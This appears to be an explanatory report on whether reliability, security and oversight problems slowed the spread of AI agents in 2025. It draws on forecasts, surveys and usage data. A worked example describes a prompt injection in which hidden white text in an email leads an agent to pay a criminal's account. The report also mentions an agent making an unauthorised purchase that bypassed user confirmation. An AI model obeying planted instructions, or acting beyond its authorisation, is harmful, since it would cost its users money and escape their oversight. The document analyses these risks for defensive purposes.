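# Did reliability, security and oversight problems constrain the growth of AI agents in 2025?

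## What AI agents are and how their problems could limit their growth

An AI agent is a system that uses a language model to choose and carry out a series of actions toward a goal a person has set. It acts through tools, which are ordinary software functions such as searching a mailbox, querying a database or submitting a payment form. An agent with access to a company's bank account can pay an unpaid invoice, whereas a chatbot asked about the invoice just produces text about it.

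AI companies went into 2025 forecasting that agents would join the workforce within the year. Sceptics thought that unreliable work, attacks and weak monitoring would limit their use. Counting the agents in use is not enough to show who was closer to the truth, because a company may decide against agents for unrelated reasons such as price, and the agents it does use may have far fewer powers than their makers advertised.

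### The agent loop

Most AI agents work in a loop. A person states a goal, and a program sends it to the model with a list of tools. The model returns either a finished answer or a request to use a tool, such as searching the mailbox for "invoice". The program carries out the request, adds the result to the text the model has received so far, and calls the model again. The loop continues until the model returns an answer or the program reaches a limit set by the developer, such as a maximum number of rounds. *Building effective agents*, a guide for developers that the AI company Anthropic published in December 2024, emphasizes the results returned to the model, because the output of a tool or test gives the agent something real to check its progress against. The developer can also add checkpoints where the loop pauses for a person.

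A workflow also uses a language model, but programmers set the sequence of steps in advance and the model carries out only some of them. An invoice workflow might extract the amount from each email, compare it with the purchase order and put the result in a clerk's queue, always in that order. An agent with the same job might look elsewhere for the purchase order, write to the supplier or skip the comparison. Anthropic recommends workflows for well-defined tasks and agents for open-ended ones where nobody can list the steps beforehand, and warns that agents cost more and that their errors can compound. If each step has a 95% chance of success and no mistakes are corrected, a four-step task succeeds about 81% of the time and a twenty-step task about 36%. Agents sometimes correct their own errors, so these figures are at best a rough guide.

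Companies often blur the distinction between workflows and agents. The software developer Simon Willison, in a blog post with the same title as the guide, *Building effective agents*, complained that people who talk about agents mostly assume that everyone else shares their definition. According to The Decoder's *AI agents in 2025 will be all about managing inflated expectations* (2025), many companies that claimed to offer agents were connecting prompts to each other or to a database. So a company that reports using agents may be running workflows, and any count based on companies' own labels will be too high.

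### How much the user still decides

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, sorted agents by the role left to the user:

- **L1, operator.** The user directs each step and the agent helps on request.
- **L2, collaborator.** User and agent share the planning and the work, and the user can take over at any moment.
- **L3, consultant.** The agent leads and asks the user for expertise and preferences.
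- **L4, approver.** The agent turns to the user only when something blocks it, such as a missing password or a consequential action that needs a signature.
- **L5, observer.** The user can read the activity log and press an emergency off-switch, and that is all.

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 30 agents and includes only products at L2 or above. The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), which grades agents that companies build for themselves, uses the same scale.

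Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design decision, separate from how capable the model is and how many tools it has. A program that runs calculations all day without supervision has high autonomy even though it can do little else, while a very capable agent that must ask before every action has low autonomy. This matters for growth because a worried company can keep the same model and give it less autonomy. Lowering it to L4, where the agent asks for approval of consequential actions, may add less oversight than it appears to, though. Feng and colleagues warn that a disengaged user may approve requests without reading them, and that the agent must first recognise which actions are consequential enough to raise.

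### Delegated access and the Model Context Protocol

Agents do most of their useful work on platforms, meaning separate services or applications with their own accounts, permissions and logs, such as a mail service, a customer database or a shop's website. An agent usually needs delegated access to act on a platform, which is permission to use a person's account, in most cases through a stored token or key. The common standard is OAuth, which lets people grant an application access without sharing their password. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) describes the account holder issuing a token that records their consent, what it covers and how long it lasts. For example, a token might let an application read a calendar for thirty days and do nothing else.

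OAuth suits agents poorly in places. According to *AI Identity* (2026), it assumes that a human is present to consent and that one application connects directly to one service, but an agent may act hours after its user has left. Developers who use the standard unchanged either let the agent replay the user's own token or give it a broad permanent key. In *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a paper for the OpenID Foundation, which maintains login standards, South (2025) calls replaying a user's credentials impersonation, because the platform logs the agent's action as the user's own. South contrasts this with true delegation, in which the credential identifies both the user and the agent. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) proposed delegating through a token that the user signs, with references to both identities and an expiry date. South judges that existing OAuth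 methods work well for an agent inside one company's systems but have serious gaps once the agent crosses into somebody else's.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common standard for connecting agents to outside tools and data. Anthropic released it in November 2024 because, according to the company's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol*, every new data source needed its own custom connector. Linking ten agents to fifty platforms would take 500 connectors if developers built one for each pair, but only 60 implementations of a shared standard, one for each agent and platform. Under MCP, a server connected to the platform publishes a list of tools, and the agent's application reads the list and calls the tools. By the end of 2025, 20 of the 30 products that Staufer and colleagues catalogued supported MCP.

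South notes that MCP's initial design had no authentication and that, although its developers then settled on OAuth, MCP servers in October 2025 still often relied on custom code to log in to the platforms behind them. Model Context Protocol (2026) announced a July 2026 revision that brought authorisation closer to ordinary OAuth practice. By then, Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) was reporting over 400 million monthly downloads of the protocol's developer kits, four times the figure at the start of the year. Automated software builds account for many such downloads, so the number is a poor measure of how many agents are at work. During 2025, MCP made agents easier to connect, but it also put more platforms within reach of an agent that had gone wrong.

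### One task on four platforms

Suppose a manager at a small manufacturer asks an agent to deal with a customer's email. The customer wants a meeting about a faulty delivery and has attached an invoice for the cost of returning the goods. To carry out this one instruction, the agent has to read the email, look up the customer's record, book the meeting and pay the invoice.

| Step and platform | Access the agent needs | What can go wrong | Who could notice |
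|---|---|---|---|
| Read the email (mail service) | Permission to read the mailbox, often all of it | It misreads the request, or follows instructions that an outsider has planted in the message | The manager, if she reads the email as well |
| Look up the customer (customer database) | Permission to read records, and to edit them if it logs the contact | It picks the wrong one of two similar names, or retrieves more than it needs | A database administrator, who would find a valid query in the log and little reason to question it |
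| Book the meeting (calendar) | Permission to change the manager's calendar and send invitations | It books the wrong time, or copies private details from the record into the invitation | The people invited, probably within the day |
| Pay the invoice (payment service) | Permission to send money, perhaps up to a limit | It pays the wrong account or the wrong amount, pays twice, or skips a confirmation | An approver, if the firm has one; the bank's fraud check; otherwise an accountant at the end of the month |

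OpenAI's Operator agent provides a real example of the risk in the payment row. It made an unauthorised purchase that bypassed user confirmation, and *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites the case among its motivating examples.

Here are two ways the task could go wrong. First, the database might hold two customers with nearly the same name, and the agent might open the wrong record and pay the invoice to the bank account listed there. Second, the email might come from a criminal who has written in it, in white type on a white background, that the customer's bank details have changed and that any assistant handling the message should use the new ones. If the agent uses them, the criminal has carried out a prompt injection, an attack in which an agent follows instructions contained in text it reads. The attack works because the model receives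 the manager's request and the stranger's email in the same stream of text.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) explains the attack through an old idea in computer security, the confused deputy, in which an intermediary uses its own authority on behalf of someone who has none. Here, the agent uses its access to the firm's bank account on behalf of a criminal who has no right to that access. The paper notes that an inbox is both something the agent needs permission to read and a source of hostile instructions. The token cannot prevent the attack because it determines whether the agent may make payments, and the agent is allowed to make either payment.

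### Reliability, security and oversight problems

The wrong record is a reliability problem. Reliability is how consistently an agent does a task correctly over repeated runs and changing conditions, not its average score. Rabanser and colleagues divide it into consistency, robustness to small changes, predictability (whether the agent's stated confidence matches its results) and limits on the harm when it fails. They exclude deliberate attacks. To measure consistency, they run each task many times, take the success rate $p$, and average $(2p-1)^2$ over all the tasks. Two agents that both succeed 75% of the time can therefore score differently. An agent that always gets the same three-quarters of the tasks right and always fails the rest scores 1, while an agent with a 75% chance on every task scores 0.25. An employer can keep the first agent away from the tasks it fails, but someone has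 to check all of the second agent's work.

In a security problem, an outside adversary makes the agent act against the interests of the person it works for, as whoever wrote the white text did. Oversight is the means by which people see, approve, correct or stop what an agent does, and monitoring is the part of it that records and checks the agent's actions. The firm has an oversight problem if nobody could have caught either payment before the money left, or worked out afterwards what had happened. An out-of-scope action is any action the agent was not authorised to take, whether or not an attacker caused it.

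These problems make one another worse. After both the honest mistake and the fraud, the payment service's log shows an authorised payment from the firm's account. In *Systematization of Knowledge*, a review of MCP's risks, Gaire, Gyawali and colleagues (2025) write that the boundary between a model's errors and a security breach dissolves in such systems. The mistake calls for tidier customer records and the fraud for distrust of email text. To choose between these remedies, an investigator has to connect the email's contents to the record the agent opened and the account number it paid. None of the four platforms has a record linking all three. If the agent was impersonating the manager, the bank cannot tell that an agent took part.

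Someone outside the platforms would have to keep a record that connects agents' actions across them. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends logging the full sequence of actions, with a lasting identifier for each agent. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says that when several agents share a task, whoever runs the layer that coordinates them should keep the record coherent across organisations. That could easily be a software vendor the manufacturer has never spoken to.

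As a stopgap, firms can require an agent to ask for approval before it acts, and the less reliable the agent, the more often they will want it to ask. But South expects users to face thousands of these requests and start approving them by reflex, which is when a planted instruction gets through. Granting broad permission in advance avoids the requests but gives the agent more access than most tasks need. I know of no setting that avoids both problems.

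### Three forms of constraint

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) warned in January 2026 that unchecked security risks in agent systems could undermine consumer confidence and curb adoption. Reliability and oversight problems could do the same. These problems could constrain growth in any of three ways.

Reliability, security and oversight problems could lead fewer organisations to deploy agents. The evidence would be companies that considered agents but rejected them, citing one of these problems, ideally in a document from the time, such as a failed security review. Adoption would also likely be lowest where mistakes are expensive and hard to undo, even among tasks that cost about the same to automate.

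Companies might deploy agents with narrower powers. The manufacturer could let its agent read, look up and book, but have it draft the payment for the manager to send. A count of deployments would miss this constraint, because it would count this agent the same as one with full control of the account. Deployments could triple in a year while all of them stayed at L2. Measuring the constraint requires data on autonomy levels, read-only tokens, spending limits and mandatory approvals, and on how far these settings fall short of what the product can do.

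Organisations might also withdraw agents after failures. To establish this, researchers need evidence that an organisation used an agent, that the agent failed, and that the organisation then shut it down and gave the failure as the reason. A single survey cannot provide this evidence because a company that has switched off its agent looks the same as one that never had one, so researchers have to return to the same companies.

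Cost, difficult integration and unclear value would also lower a count of agents in use. In its preview of 2025, TechTarget listed three obstacles: scattered data, a lack of knowledge about how to design agent processes, and doubts about trust in the underlying models. Only the last is clearly a problem of reliability, security or oversight. Companies may also limit what their systems can do for other reasons. Anthropic advises developers to choose the simplest system that does the job, so a company that picks a workflow over an agent may just be saving money. Changes over time are better evidence of the cause. If a company widens its agent's powers soon after it installs better logging, oversight was probably the limit. A jump in use when prices fall suggests that the limit was cost.

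Other possible limits on growth, such as cost, integration and unclear value, overlap with reliability, security and oversight problems. An unreliable agent raises costs if the firm has to pay a clerk to check every payment. Security reviews lengthen integration, and a pilot project whose results vary from week to week will seem to have unclear value. In a survey, a manager may answer "cost" when the underlying problem is reliability, or "security" because it sounds more respectable than not wanting to spend the money.

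## What was forecast for 2025

Optimists and sceptics mostly agreed that companies would try agents in 2025. They disagreed about how much work the agents would do and how reliably. Few said what result would prove them wrong.

### OpenAI's forecasts

The best-known forecast came from Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, on 6 January 2025. He wrote in *Reflections* (Altman, 2025) that during the year "we may see the first AI agents 'join the workforce'" and that they might "materially change the output of companies". NDTV's *AI Agents In Workforce This Year* (2025) quoted him accurately but also said that agents "will" join the workforce.

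Because Altman's forecast is hedged with "may", it cannot fail if taken literally. Without the hedge, it requires agents to do work that a company would otherwise give to employees, and to noticeably change what the company produces. He set no threshold for either, and the word "first" suggests that a few companies would be enough. Counts of the firms that have bought agents can't show whether the forecast came true, because a firm can buy an agent without changing what it produces.

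Altman had good information about OpenAI's unreleased products. He also had a reason to be optimistic in public. He wrote in the same post that the company had not expected to need "such a crazy amount of capital", and investors are more likely to provide it if they think agents are about to do paid work.

In January 2025, Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's chief product officer, said at the World Economic Forum in Davos that 2025 would be the year of "ChatGPT doing things in the real world for you". According to The New Yorker, he gave filling out online forms and booking restaurants as examples, and later added, "We're going to be able to do that, no question."

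Some of OpenAI's customers could soon test this, because the company released Operator, an agent that works through a web browser, the same month. OpenAI advertised it for forms, groceries and travel. The Verge reported that many users found it buggy and slow but also saw it as a significant step. Weil didn't mention reliability. He was right if he meant that ChatGPT would sometimes complete a booking, but the reviews suggest he was wrong if he meant that people could hand over a booking and stop thinking about it.

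### Deloitte's and Gartner's percentages

The consultancy Deloitte predicted that 25% of companies using generative AI would launch agent pilots or proofs of concept in 2025, and that 50% would in 2027. It defined agents as software that completes complex tasks with little or no supervision, and excluded chatbots and "co-pilots", which only respond to a user's prompts.

In its press release of 19 November 2024, however, Deloitte predicted that the same 25% would "deploy" agents rather than pilot them. A company that tested an agent for a month and then dropped it would count towards the pilot forecast but hardly towards the deployment one. Deloitte also reported that only 30% of generative AI pilots reached full production. If agents did no better, of every 1,000 companies using generative AI, 250 would run a pilot and about 75 would end up with an agent in production. FutureCIO reported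 on a Deloitte survey of 2,773 senior staff in which 26% of organisations were exploring agent development "to a large extent". That would meet the forecast if exploring counted as piloting, but a company can explore agents without building one.

Deloitte benefits from interest in agents, and it also uses the 25% figure on *Agentic AI*, a web page promoting the technology to businesses. In its original article, though, Deloitte warned that "Getting the job right most of the time isn't enough" and noted that Devin, an agent sold as an autonomous software engineer, had resolved only about 14% of the real coding problems in a recent test. It advised companies to begin with low-risk tasks, non-critical data and human oversight. So Deloitte was predicting many experiments, most of them with agents given limited powers.

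The most quoted pessimistic forecast came from the research firm Gartner (2025), which predicted in June 2025 that companies would cancel over 40% of agentic AI projects by the end of 2027 because of "escalating costs, unclear business value or inadequate risk controls". That deadline hasn't passed, and the forecast will be hard to check even when it does, because Gartner's announcement didn't include a definition of a project or specify whether the 40% includes projects that start in 2026 or 2027.

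Only one of Gartner's three causes, inadequate risk controls, is clearly a security or oversight problem. But Anushree Verma, the Gartner analyst quoted in the announcement, also said that current models lacked the maturity to achieve complex business goals on their own or follow nuanced instructions over time. This immaturity is partly a reliability problem, and it may be why the business value was unclear.

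Agent projects could be cancelled at the 40% rate Gartner forecast and still do better than generative AI pilots, 70% of which never reached full production, according to Deloitte. The comparison is rough, because a pilot that never reaches production has not always been cancelled. Cancellations are also compatible with rapid growth, and Gartner forecast both. In the same announcement, it predicted that agents would make at least 15% of day-to-day work decisions by 2028, up from none in 2024, and that 33% of business software applications would include them by then. Two months later, Gartner (2025) predicted that 40% of such applications would have "task-specific" agents by the end of 2026. Gartner sells research and conference places to companies that are deciding what to do about agents, and advertised both in its June announcement, so alarm and excitement about agents are both good for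 its business.

### Forecasts of unreliable agents

Some of the caution came from people at companies selling AI. Logan Kilpatrick, who ran Google's AI Studio for developers, thought that agents "still need a little more work" before companies could offer them to a billion users. According to The Decoder, he reasoned that a capability typically takes about twelve months to go from technically possible to widely adopted, which put meaningful deployment closer to 2026. He did expect AI vision to go mainstream in 2025. A general-purpose agent that worked well for a mass public in 2025 would refute his forecast about agents, but the growth of specialised agents among programmers would not.

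In June 2024, Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's consumer AI business, thought that models might handle narrow tasks autonomously within two years but would need two more generations to do so consistently. He thought the difficulty was getting a model to match each request to the right software function. Models did this correctly about 80% of the time, and he thought users would need 99% before they trusted an agent. If a task requires five correct choices of this kind, an agent succeeds about 33% of the time at 80% accuracy and about 95% of the time at 99%. Suleyman expected the improvement to require about a hundred times more computing power. His forecast would be wrong if users handed over consequential work to agents that were still at 80%, or if agents reached 99% much sooner than he expected and users still didn't trust them.

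*AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario of AI development published in April 2025, gives the fullest cautious forecast for 2025, although Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and the colleagues who wrote it with them are better known for expecting very rapid progress. In an interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said they wanted the scenario to be as plausible as possible for its level of detail, and that they valued specific hypotheses even where a particular one was unlikely. The overall timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median estimate when they began writing.

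In the scenario, companies in mid-2025 advertise agents as personal assistants that can order a burrito or add up a spreadsheet. These agents ask users to confirm purchases and "struggle to get widespread usage". Specialised coding and research agents are starting to transform those professions. Many companies find uses for agents even though they are "impressive in theory (and in cherry-picked examples), but in practice unreliable" and the best cost hundreds of dollars a month. The forecast would be wrong if consumer agents had become popular, or if coding agents had done no better than the personal assistants.

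Kilpatrick, Suleyman and *AI 2027* all expected agents to fall short mainly because of mistakes. Attacks and weak monitoring featured less in the forecasts. Gartner mentioned risk controls. Deloitte reported that 58% of early adopters of generative AI were highly concerned about sensitive data and its security, while only 23% felt highly prepared to manage the technology's risks.

### The grading of *AI 2027*

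Lifland and Kokotajlo graded their own predictions in February 2026. For each measurable prediction, AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) compares the speed of real progress with the speed in the scenario. The main result was that real progress was about 65% as fast as in the scenario.

That figure depends on the averaging method. Lifland and Kokotajlo got between 58% and 66% by averaging within each category of prediction and then across the categories. Treating the predictions individually gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, but they trusted these results less because seven of the fifteen predictions were about computing power. The result also depends on the baseline. For the length of coding task that models complete 80% of the time, progress was 1.04 times as fast as in one of their April 2025 projections but 0.66 times as fast as the line on their published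 graph, which contained an error.

Some of the individual grades are directly relevant to agents. The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion, though that includes chatbot subscriptions as well as agents. The lowest grade was for how much AI speeds up AI research. In a comment at Second Thoughts, one of the graders said this was mostly because they had revised their estimate of the starting point. AI Futures Project acknowledged in reply to a reader that they had made the original estimate before the research organisation METR published a trial in which AI tools slowed programmers down.

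Lifland and Kokotajlo graded the descriptions of agents by judgement. They rated the passage on personal assistants correct because OpenAI had advertised its ChatGPT agent in July 2025 with a demonstration of booking a trip, and because such products had struggled to find users, though they gave no usage figures. They found the passage on unreliable agents "broadly accurate", adding that coding agents were possibly a little more reliable than they had expected. As evidence for the rise of coding agents, they cited Anthropic's Claude Code, which by September 2025 had annualised revenue of over $500 million and had grown more than tenfold in usage in three months. These verdicts seem fair to me, but the two had a lot of latitude because they were grading their own forecasts without numerical thresholds, and phrases like "many companies" are hard to get wrong.

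In July 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo, now with a third colleague, raised the overall estimate to roughly 70–90% of the scenario's pace. They had dropped the mid-2025 benchmark predictions and the late-2025 computing predictions from their grading, which may explain some of the rise. The update therefore doesn't show that the scenario's account of 2025 was more accurate than it looked in February.

### Did agents join the workforce?

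A year after Altman's post, the computer scientist and writer Cal Newport wrote in *Why Didn’t AI “Join the Workforce” in 2025* that agents had not done so. By his account, the industry saw agents become good at programming and assumed that the skill would carry over to other kinds of work. But no equivalent of Claude Code or OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, appeared for other work. ChatGPT agent spent fourteen minutes failing to select a value from a drop-down menu on a property website, a task much like the form-filling that Weil had promised. Newport concluded that nobody yet knows how to build the digital employees the industry had predicted.

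He had support from two well-known critics of the hype. Gary Marcus, in *AI Agents have, so far, mostly been a dud*, argued that language models imitate the words people use in a task without understanding what it means to delete a database, and that a task with many steps gives them many chances to go wrong. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, called agents "cognitively lacking" that autumn, as quoted in Newport's longer New Yorker article, *Why A.I. Didn’t Transform Our Lives in 2025* (2025). Karpathy thought "Decade of the Agent" was a better description than the year of the agent.

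The best reply to Newport is that programmers are part of the workforce. Coding agents chose their own steps, changed real software and quickly attracted paying customers. Altman predicted only the "first" agents and didn't say they would work in every profession. Newport treats coding agents as an achievement of "previous years", but Anthropic first released Claude Code in February 2025, so its growth came in the year Altman was forecasting. Wiblin notes that within two months of calling agents "slop", Karpathy was describing them as "alien tools" that were "rocking the profession".

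This reply supports part of Altman's forecast. Karpathy's reversal was about programming, so it is little evidence about agents in accounts departments or travel agencies. Revenue shows that customers valued coding agents, but not that the customers' output changed materially. METR's trial found that AI tools slowed programmers down, but it tested tools from early 2025. Anthropic's technical staff later gave a median estimate that AI doubled their coding speed, though staff estimates are weak evidence, particularly from the company that makes the tool. The first agents probably did join the workforce in software, but Altman's claim about companies' output remains unproven.

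The split between coding and other uses is what one would expect if reliability and oversight problems were holding agents back. A programmer can test an agent's work and discard a bad change before it reaches anyone, but a wrong payment may be impossible to recover. The split may also have other causes. One of Newport's readers suggested that code is a more structured problem, and that coding agents appeal to executives with budgets while booking agents mostly help consumers.

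### Definitions and interests

Much of the disagreement between Newport and his critics is about what counts as an agent. If any product sold as an agent counts, agents joined the workforce in large numbers, partly because companies renamed existing products. Lazzaro (2025) reported in March that OpenAI seemed to change its definition frequently and that many former "AI assistants" were now called "agents". Gartner called such renaming "agent washing" and estimated that only about 130 of the thousands of companies selling agents had a real one. If an agent must choose and carry out its own actions, coding agents qualify and most of the renamed assistants don't. If it must take on any project an employee could, which is what Newport had in mind, no agent joined the workforce in 2025.

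The same choice of definition affects Gartner's own forecast. If a company cancelled a relabelled chatbot, the cancellation would count toward the 40% under the seller's definition, even though no agent had failed.

Sellers gain from a broad definition. Marc Benioff, the chief executive of Salesforce, which sells agents to businesses, promised a "digital labor revolution" worth trillions of dollars and claimed that he would be the last head of the company to manage only humans. In August, Goldman (2025) contrasted this with the views of researchers at a conference in Berkeley, several of whom saw "narrow wins" in areas such as coding. Critics have an interest in a narrow definition, since writers known for scepticism have an audience to keep. Kilpatrick's and Suleyman's caution deserves extra weight because both worked for companies that stood to profit from enthusiasm about agents.

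Deloitte changed its measure before its earlier forecast came due. The earlier forecast was about pilots at companies already using generative AI. In December 2025, Deloitte (2025) predicted that as many as 75% of companies "may invest" in agentic AI by the end of 2026. A company can invest in agents just by paying for a software subscription that includes one, so the new forecast could prove right even if the one about pilots was wrong.

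## How far agents spread: surveys and usage records

Most large companies had tried AI agents by mid-2025, but only about a quarter had moved beyond trials. That share rose to about two-fifths a year later. The clearest evidence of heavy use is for coding agents, while OpenAI's best-known consumer agent lost most of its early users. Only a little over a third of people surveyed in 2026 thought AI of any kind had raised their company's earnings.

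Three consultancies survey companies about agents specifically. McKinsey does so every year. It published its 2025 results in *The state of AI in 2025* (Singla, Sukharevsky and colleagues, 2025) and the next set in *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026). KPMG surveys leaders of large US companies every quarter, and reported its highest figure for 2025 in *Agent Deployment Accelerates as Organizations Build Confidence Through Early Wins* (2025). Deloitte's *AI Agents are Only the Beginning* (2026) reports a survey of companies that already had agents. The US Census Bureau surveys businesses of all sizes but asks about AI in general.

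| Survey | Date and sample | What it measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| McKinsey 2025 (Singla and colleagues) | June–July 2025; 1,993 people at all levels of their organisations | How far the organisation had got with agents, from experimenting to scaling | 62% at least experimenting; 23% scaling |
| McKinsey 2026 (Tinkoff and colleagues) | May–June 2026; 1,719 people at all levels | "To what extent is your organization using AI agents" in each business function | Scaling in at least one function: 40% of organisations with revenue of $1 billion or more (27% in 2025) and 22% of smaller ones (little changed) |
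| KPMG, quarterly | 130 US leaders in the third quarter of 2025, 237 and 204 in the first two quarters of 2026; all at companies with revenue of $1 billion or more | Whether the organisation has deployed agents | 2025: 11%, 33%, 42%, 26%. 2026: 54%, 53%, then 62% "deploying or developing" |
| Deloitte | April–June 2026; 501 US leaders working on agents, all at organisations that were at least piloting them | How far deployment had gone | 42% had tested or deployed agents; 43% had them in more than one function; 15% had several working together at scale |
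| US Census Bureau | Figures reported in August 2026; US businesses of all sizes | Whether the business uses AI of any kind | A rise from 18% to 22% in eight months |

The 62% in the first row, which optimists usually quote, includes companies that were only experimenting. *McKinsey report shows AI interest but slow scaling* (Mitchell, 2025) puts the share that had started scaling at 23%.

McKinsey's two surveys suggest that the growth over the following year came mainly from companies that were already trying out agents. Among large organisations, the share with no agents hardly changed, from 30% to 27%. The share experimenting or piloting fell from 43% to 33%, while the share scaling rose from 27% to 40%. These totals can't show how many companies gave up agents, because newcomers may have taken their place. Tracking the answers about agents from the 552 people who responded to Tinkoff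 and colleagues in both years would be a better way to find out.

Deloitte's 25% forecast for 2025 looks reasonable beside these figures, whether it meant pilots or deployment. In McKinsey's mid-2025 sample, at least a third of both large and small organisations were piloting or scaling agents, which is above the forecast if it meant pilots. The share scaling agents was 23%, which is close to the forecast if it meant deployment.

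### The fall in KPMG's figures at the end of 2025

Only KPMG's survey follows 2025 quarter by quarter. HRO Today reported that the share of large companies deploying agents tripled to 33% in the second quarter after two quarters at 11%. It reached 42% in the third quarter and then dropped to 26%. Taken literally, that drop means more than a third of the companies with agents stopped using them within about three months.

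In KPMG's *AI at Scale* (2026), Steve Chase, who led the firm's work on AI, argued that companies were not pulling back. He thought they were preparing more ambitious systems and had adopted "more sophisticated definitions of what constitutes a true agent". If so, nearly two-fifths of the companies that claimed to have agents in the third quarter didn't have them by the standard they applied in the fourth. But KPMG's next figure for deployment was 54%, so either companies relaxed their definitions again within months or deployment doubled in a single quarter.

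A change in who answered the survey is at least as likely an explanation. CIO Dive gave the third-quarter sample as 130 leaders. KPMG gave the same number for the fourth quarter, but the data tables in its release show 305 answers. If nothing had changed, fewer than one in a hundred pairs of random samples of 130 would differ by 16 points or more, so chance is a poor explanation. A different mix of industries could produce a difference that large. In KPMG's *Investment and AI Agent Deployment Surge as Execution Becomes the Differentiator* (2026), deployment in the first quarter of 2026 was 80% among technology companies, 47% among banks and 39% among asset managers and private equity firms. At those rates, shifting a fifth of the sample from technology companies to asset managers and private equity firms would lower the overall rate by about eight points, even if no company changed what it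 did.

The figures for single industries are even less reliable. Among asset managers and private equity firms, agent deployment was 39% in the first quarter of 2026 and 19% in the second, according to KPMG's *AI Investment and Agent Deployment Hold Steady Amid Growing Focus on Pragmatism* (2026). Each figure comes from a survey of only 100 people. It seems unlikely that about half of the firms using agents stopped within three months, especially as the results of the main US survey barely changed.

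*AI Agents Enterprise Adoption Hits 62%, KPMG Survey* (Blake, 2026) reported that 62% of large companies were "deploying or developing" agents in the third quarter of 2026. Some of the rise from 53% may come from the wording, because a company developing an agent may not have one in use. KPMG's series is good evidence that deployment grew from about one large US company in ten at the start of 2025 to about half by the spring of 2026. The level at the end of 2025 was probably between a quarter and two-fifths. The drop is weak evidence that companies withdrew their agents.

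Even companies that had deployed agents often used them inconsistently. In KPMG's *AI Quarterly Pulse Survey* (2026), 45% of leaders reported inconsistent use across business units at the end of 2025, up from 19% in the second quarter. Few companies had several agents working together. KPMG put the share at 9% in the first quarter of 2026 and 18% in the second, and Blake gives 25% for the third, compared with 6% across 2025.

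KPMG's international figures are much higher. *Global leaders prioritize AI investment despite economic uncertainty* (2026), which covers 20 countries in the first quarter of 2026, reports that 27% of companies were coordinating several agents, three times the US figure for the same quarter. Another 32% were deploying and scaling agents. KPMG thinks regions differ in how they use agents, with companies in the Asia-Pacific region more likely to put agents first. Leaders in different countries may also use the word "agent" differently. KPMG's next global survey, *Global AI Pulse* (2026), reported a significant move from experimentation to active adoption in a quarter when US deployment was flat.

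### Why the figures differ

McKinsey gives survey respondents a fairly strict definition of an agent, which must be able to plan and carry out several steps of a workflow autonomously. But nobody checks the answers, so the counts may include chatbots that have been relabelled as agents. The counts also don't measure how much each agent may do without approval.

The survey's 40% for large organisations includes any that had reached the scaling stage with agents in even one function, such as IT or marketing. When Tinkoff and colleagues asked about use across the organisation, only about two in ten respondents said they were scaling agents, although this figure also includes smaller organisations. No more than 12% of all respondents reported scaling agents in any single function.

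Deloitte's 15%, by contrast, is too high as a share of all companies, because Deloitte surveyed only people at organisations that were at least piloting agents. News Anyway's *Most Businesses Struggle with Agentic AI Adoption, Deloitte Survey Finds* (2026) nonetheless presented it as a share of US companies. According to McKinsey's 2026 figures, just under 60% of large organisations were at least piloting agents. If the same was true of the companies Deloitte drew on, about 9% of all large companies would have had several agents working together at scale. That is half the share KPMG found in the same months, perhaps because KPMG didn't require the agents to be working at scale. Deloitte added that many of the companies in its leading group used these systems for low-risk work with little return.

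The size of the businesses surveyed makes the largest difference. Nearly nine in ten of McKinsey's respondents work at organisations that regularly use AI in at least one function, while the Census Bureau found that 22% of US businesses use AI at all. McKinsey's "smaller" organisations include any with revenue below $1 billion, so they are not typical small businesses. About 22% of them were scaling agents, the same as the share of US businesses using any AI. Since a business without AI has no agents, the share of US businesses that knowingly used agents must have been below 22%, and probably far below. The Census figure gives a café the same weight as a national bank, so it is a poor guide to the share of workers whose employers use AI.

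All three consultancies sell advice about AI and, like Gartner, can gain from gloomy results as well as exciting ones. Companies selling equipment gain mainly from exciting ones. Cisco, which makes network equipment, surveyed 650 executives with the research firm Omdia for *The Race to Agentic AI*, and 87% thought that agentic AI had "fundamentally reshaped" their organisation or its plans. The report also calls the network the backbone of the agentic AI era. By contrast, only 9% of 400 US chief executives told KPMG in 2026 that agents were already transforming their organisation, according to InfoCom's *Οι AI agents αποδίδουν, αλλά λίγοι Αμερικανοί CEOs βλέπουν ριζικές αλλαγές* (2026). The two surveys asked different questions, but the gap is wide enough to show that a single percentage from a seller is weak evidence.

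### Coding agents and browser agents in use

Surveys record whether a company has agents, and usage records can show how much people use them. The difference between coding agents and other agents is much larger in usage records than in company surveys.

Claude Code grew rapidly in 2025. By spring 2026, 31% of large organisations in McKinsey's survey were scaling coding agents. In the 2025 survey, covered in McKinsey's *Agentic AI advances*, 24% of respondents in the technology industry reported using agents in software engineering, the highest share for any function in any industry. The corresponding figure in 2026 was 31%.

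Almost a third of respondents in 2026 said their organisation had decided against buying at least one software product or feature because it could build its own with coding agents. This is better evidence of real use than a claim to be scaling agents, because the organisation gave up something it would otherwise have paid for. However, deciding against a single feature is enough to count, and the organisation may later regret the decision.

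McKinsey identified a small group of "high performers", companies that attribute at least 5% of their earnings to AI and describe its value as significant. They were about three times as likely as other companies to say that cost had limited their use of coding agents, but the two groups were about equally likely to say this about other AI tools. The most likely reason is that high performers used coding agents far more.

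Across all of McKinsey's respondents, however, roughly two in ten organisations were scaling coding agents, and about as many were scaling other agents. The three most common uses were IT, software engineering and knowledge management, which covers finding and organising a company's own information. A mistaken search result in a knowledge management system usually does less harm than a mistaken payment.

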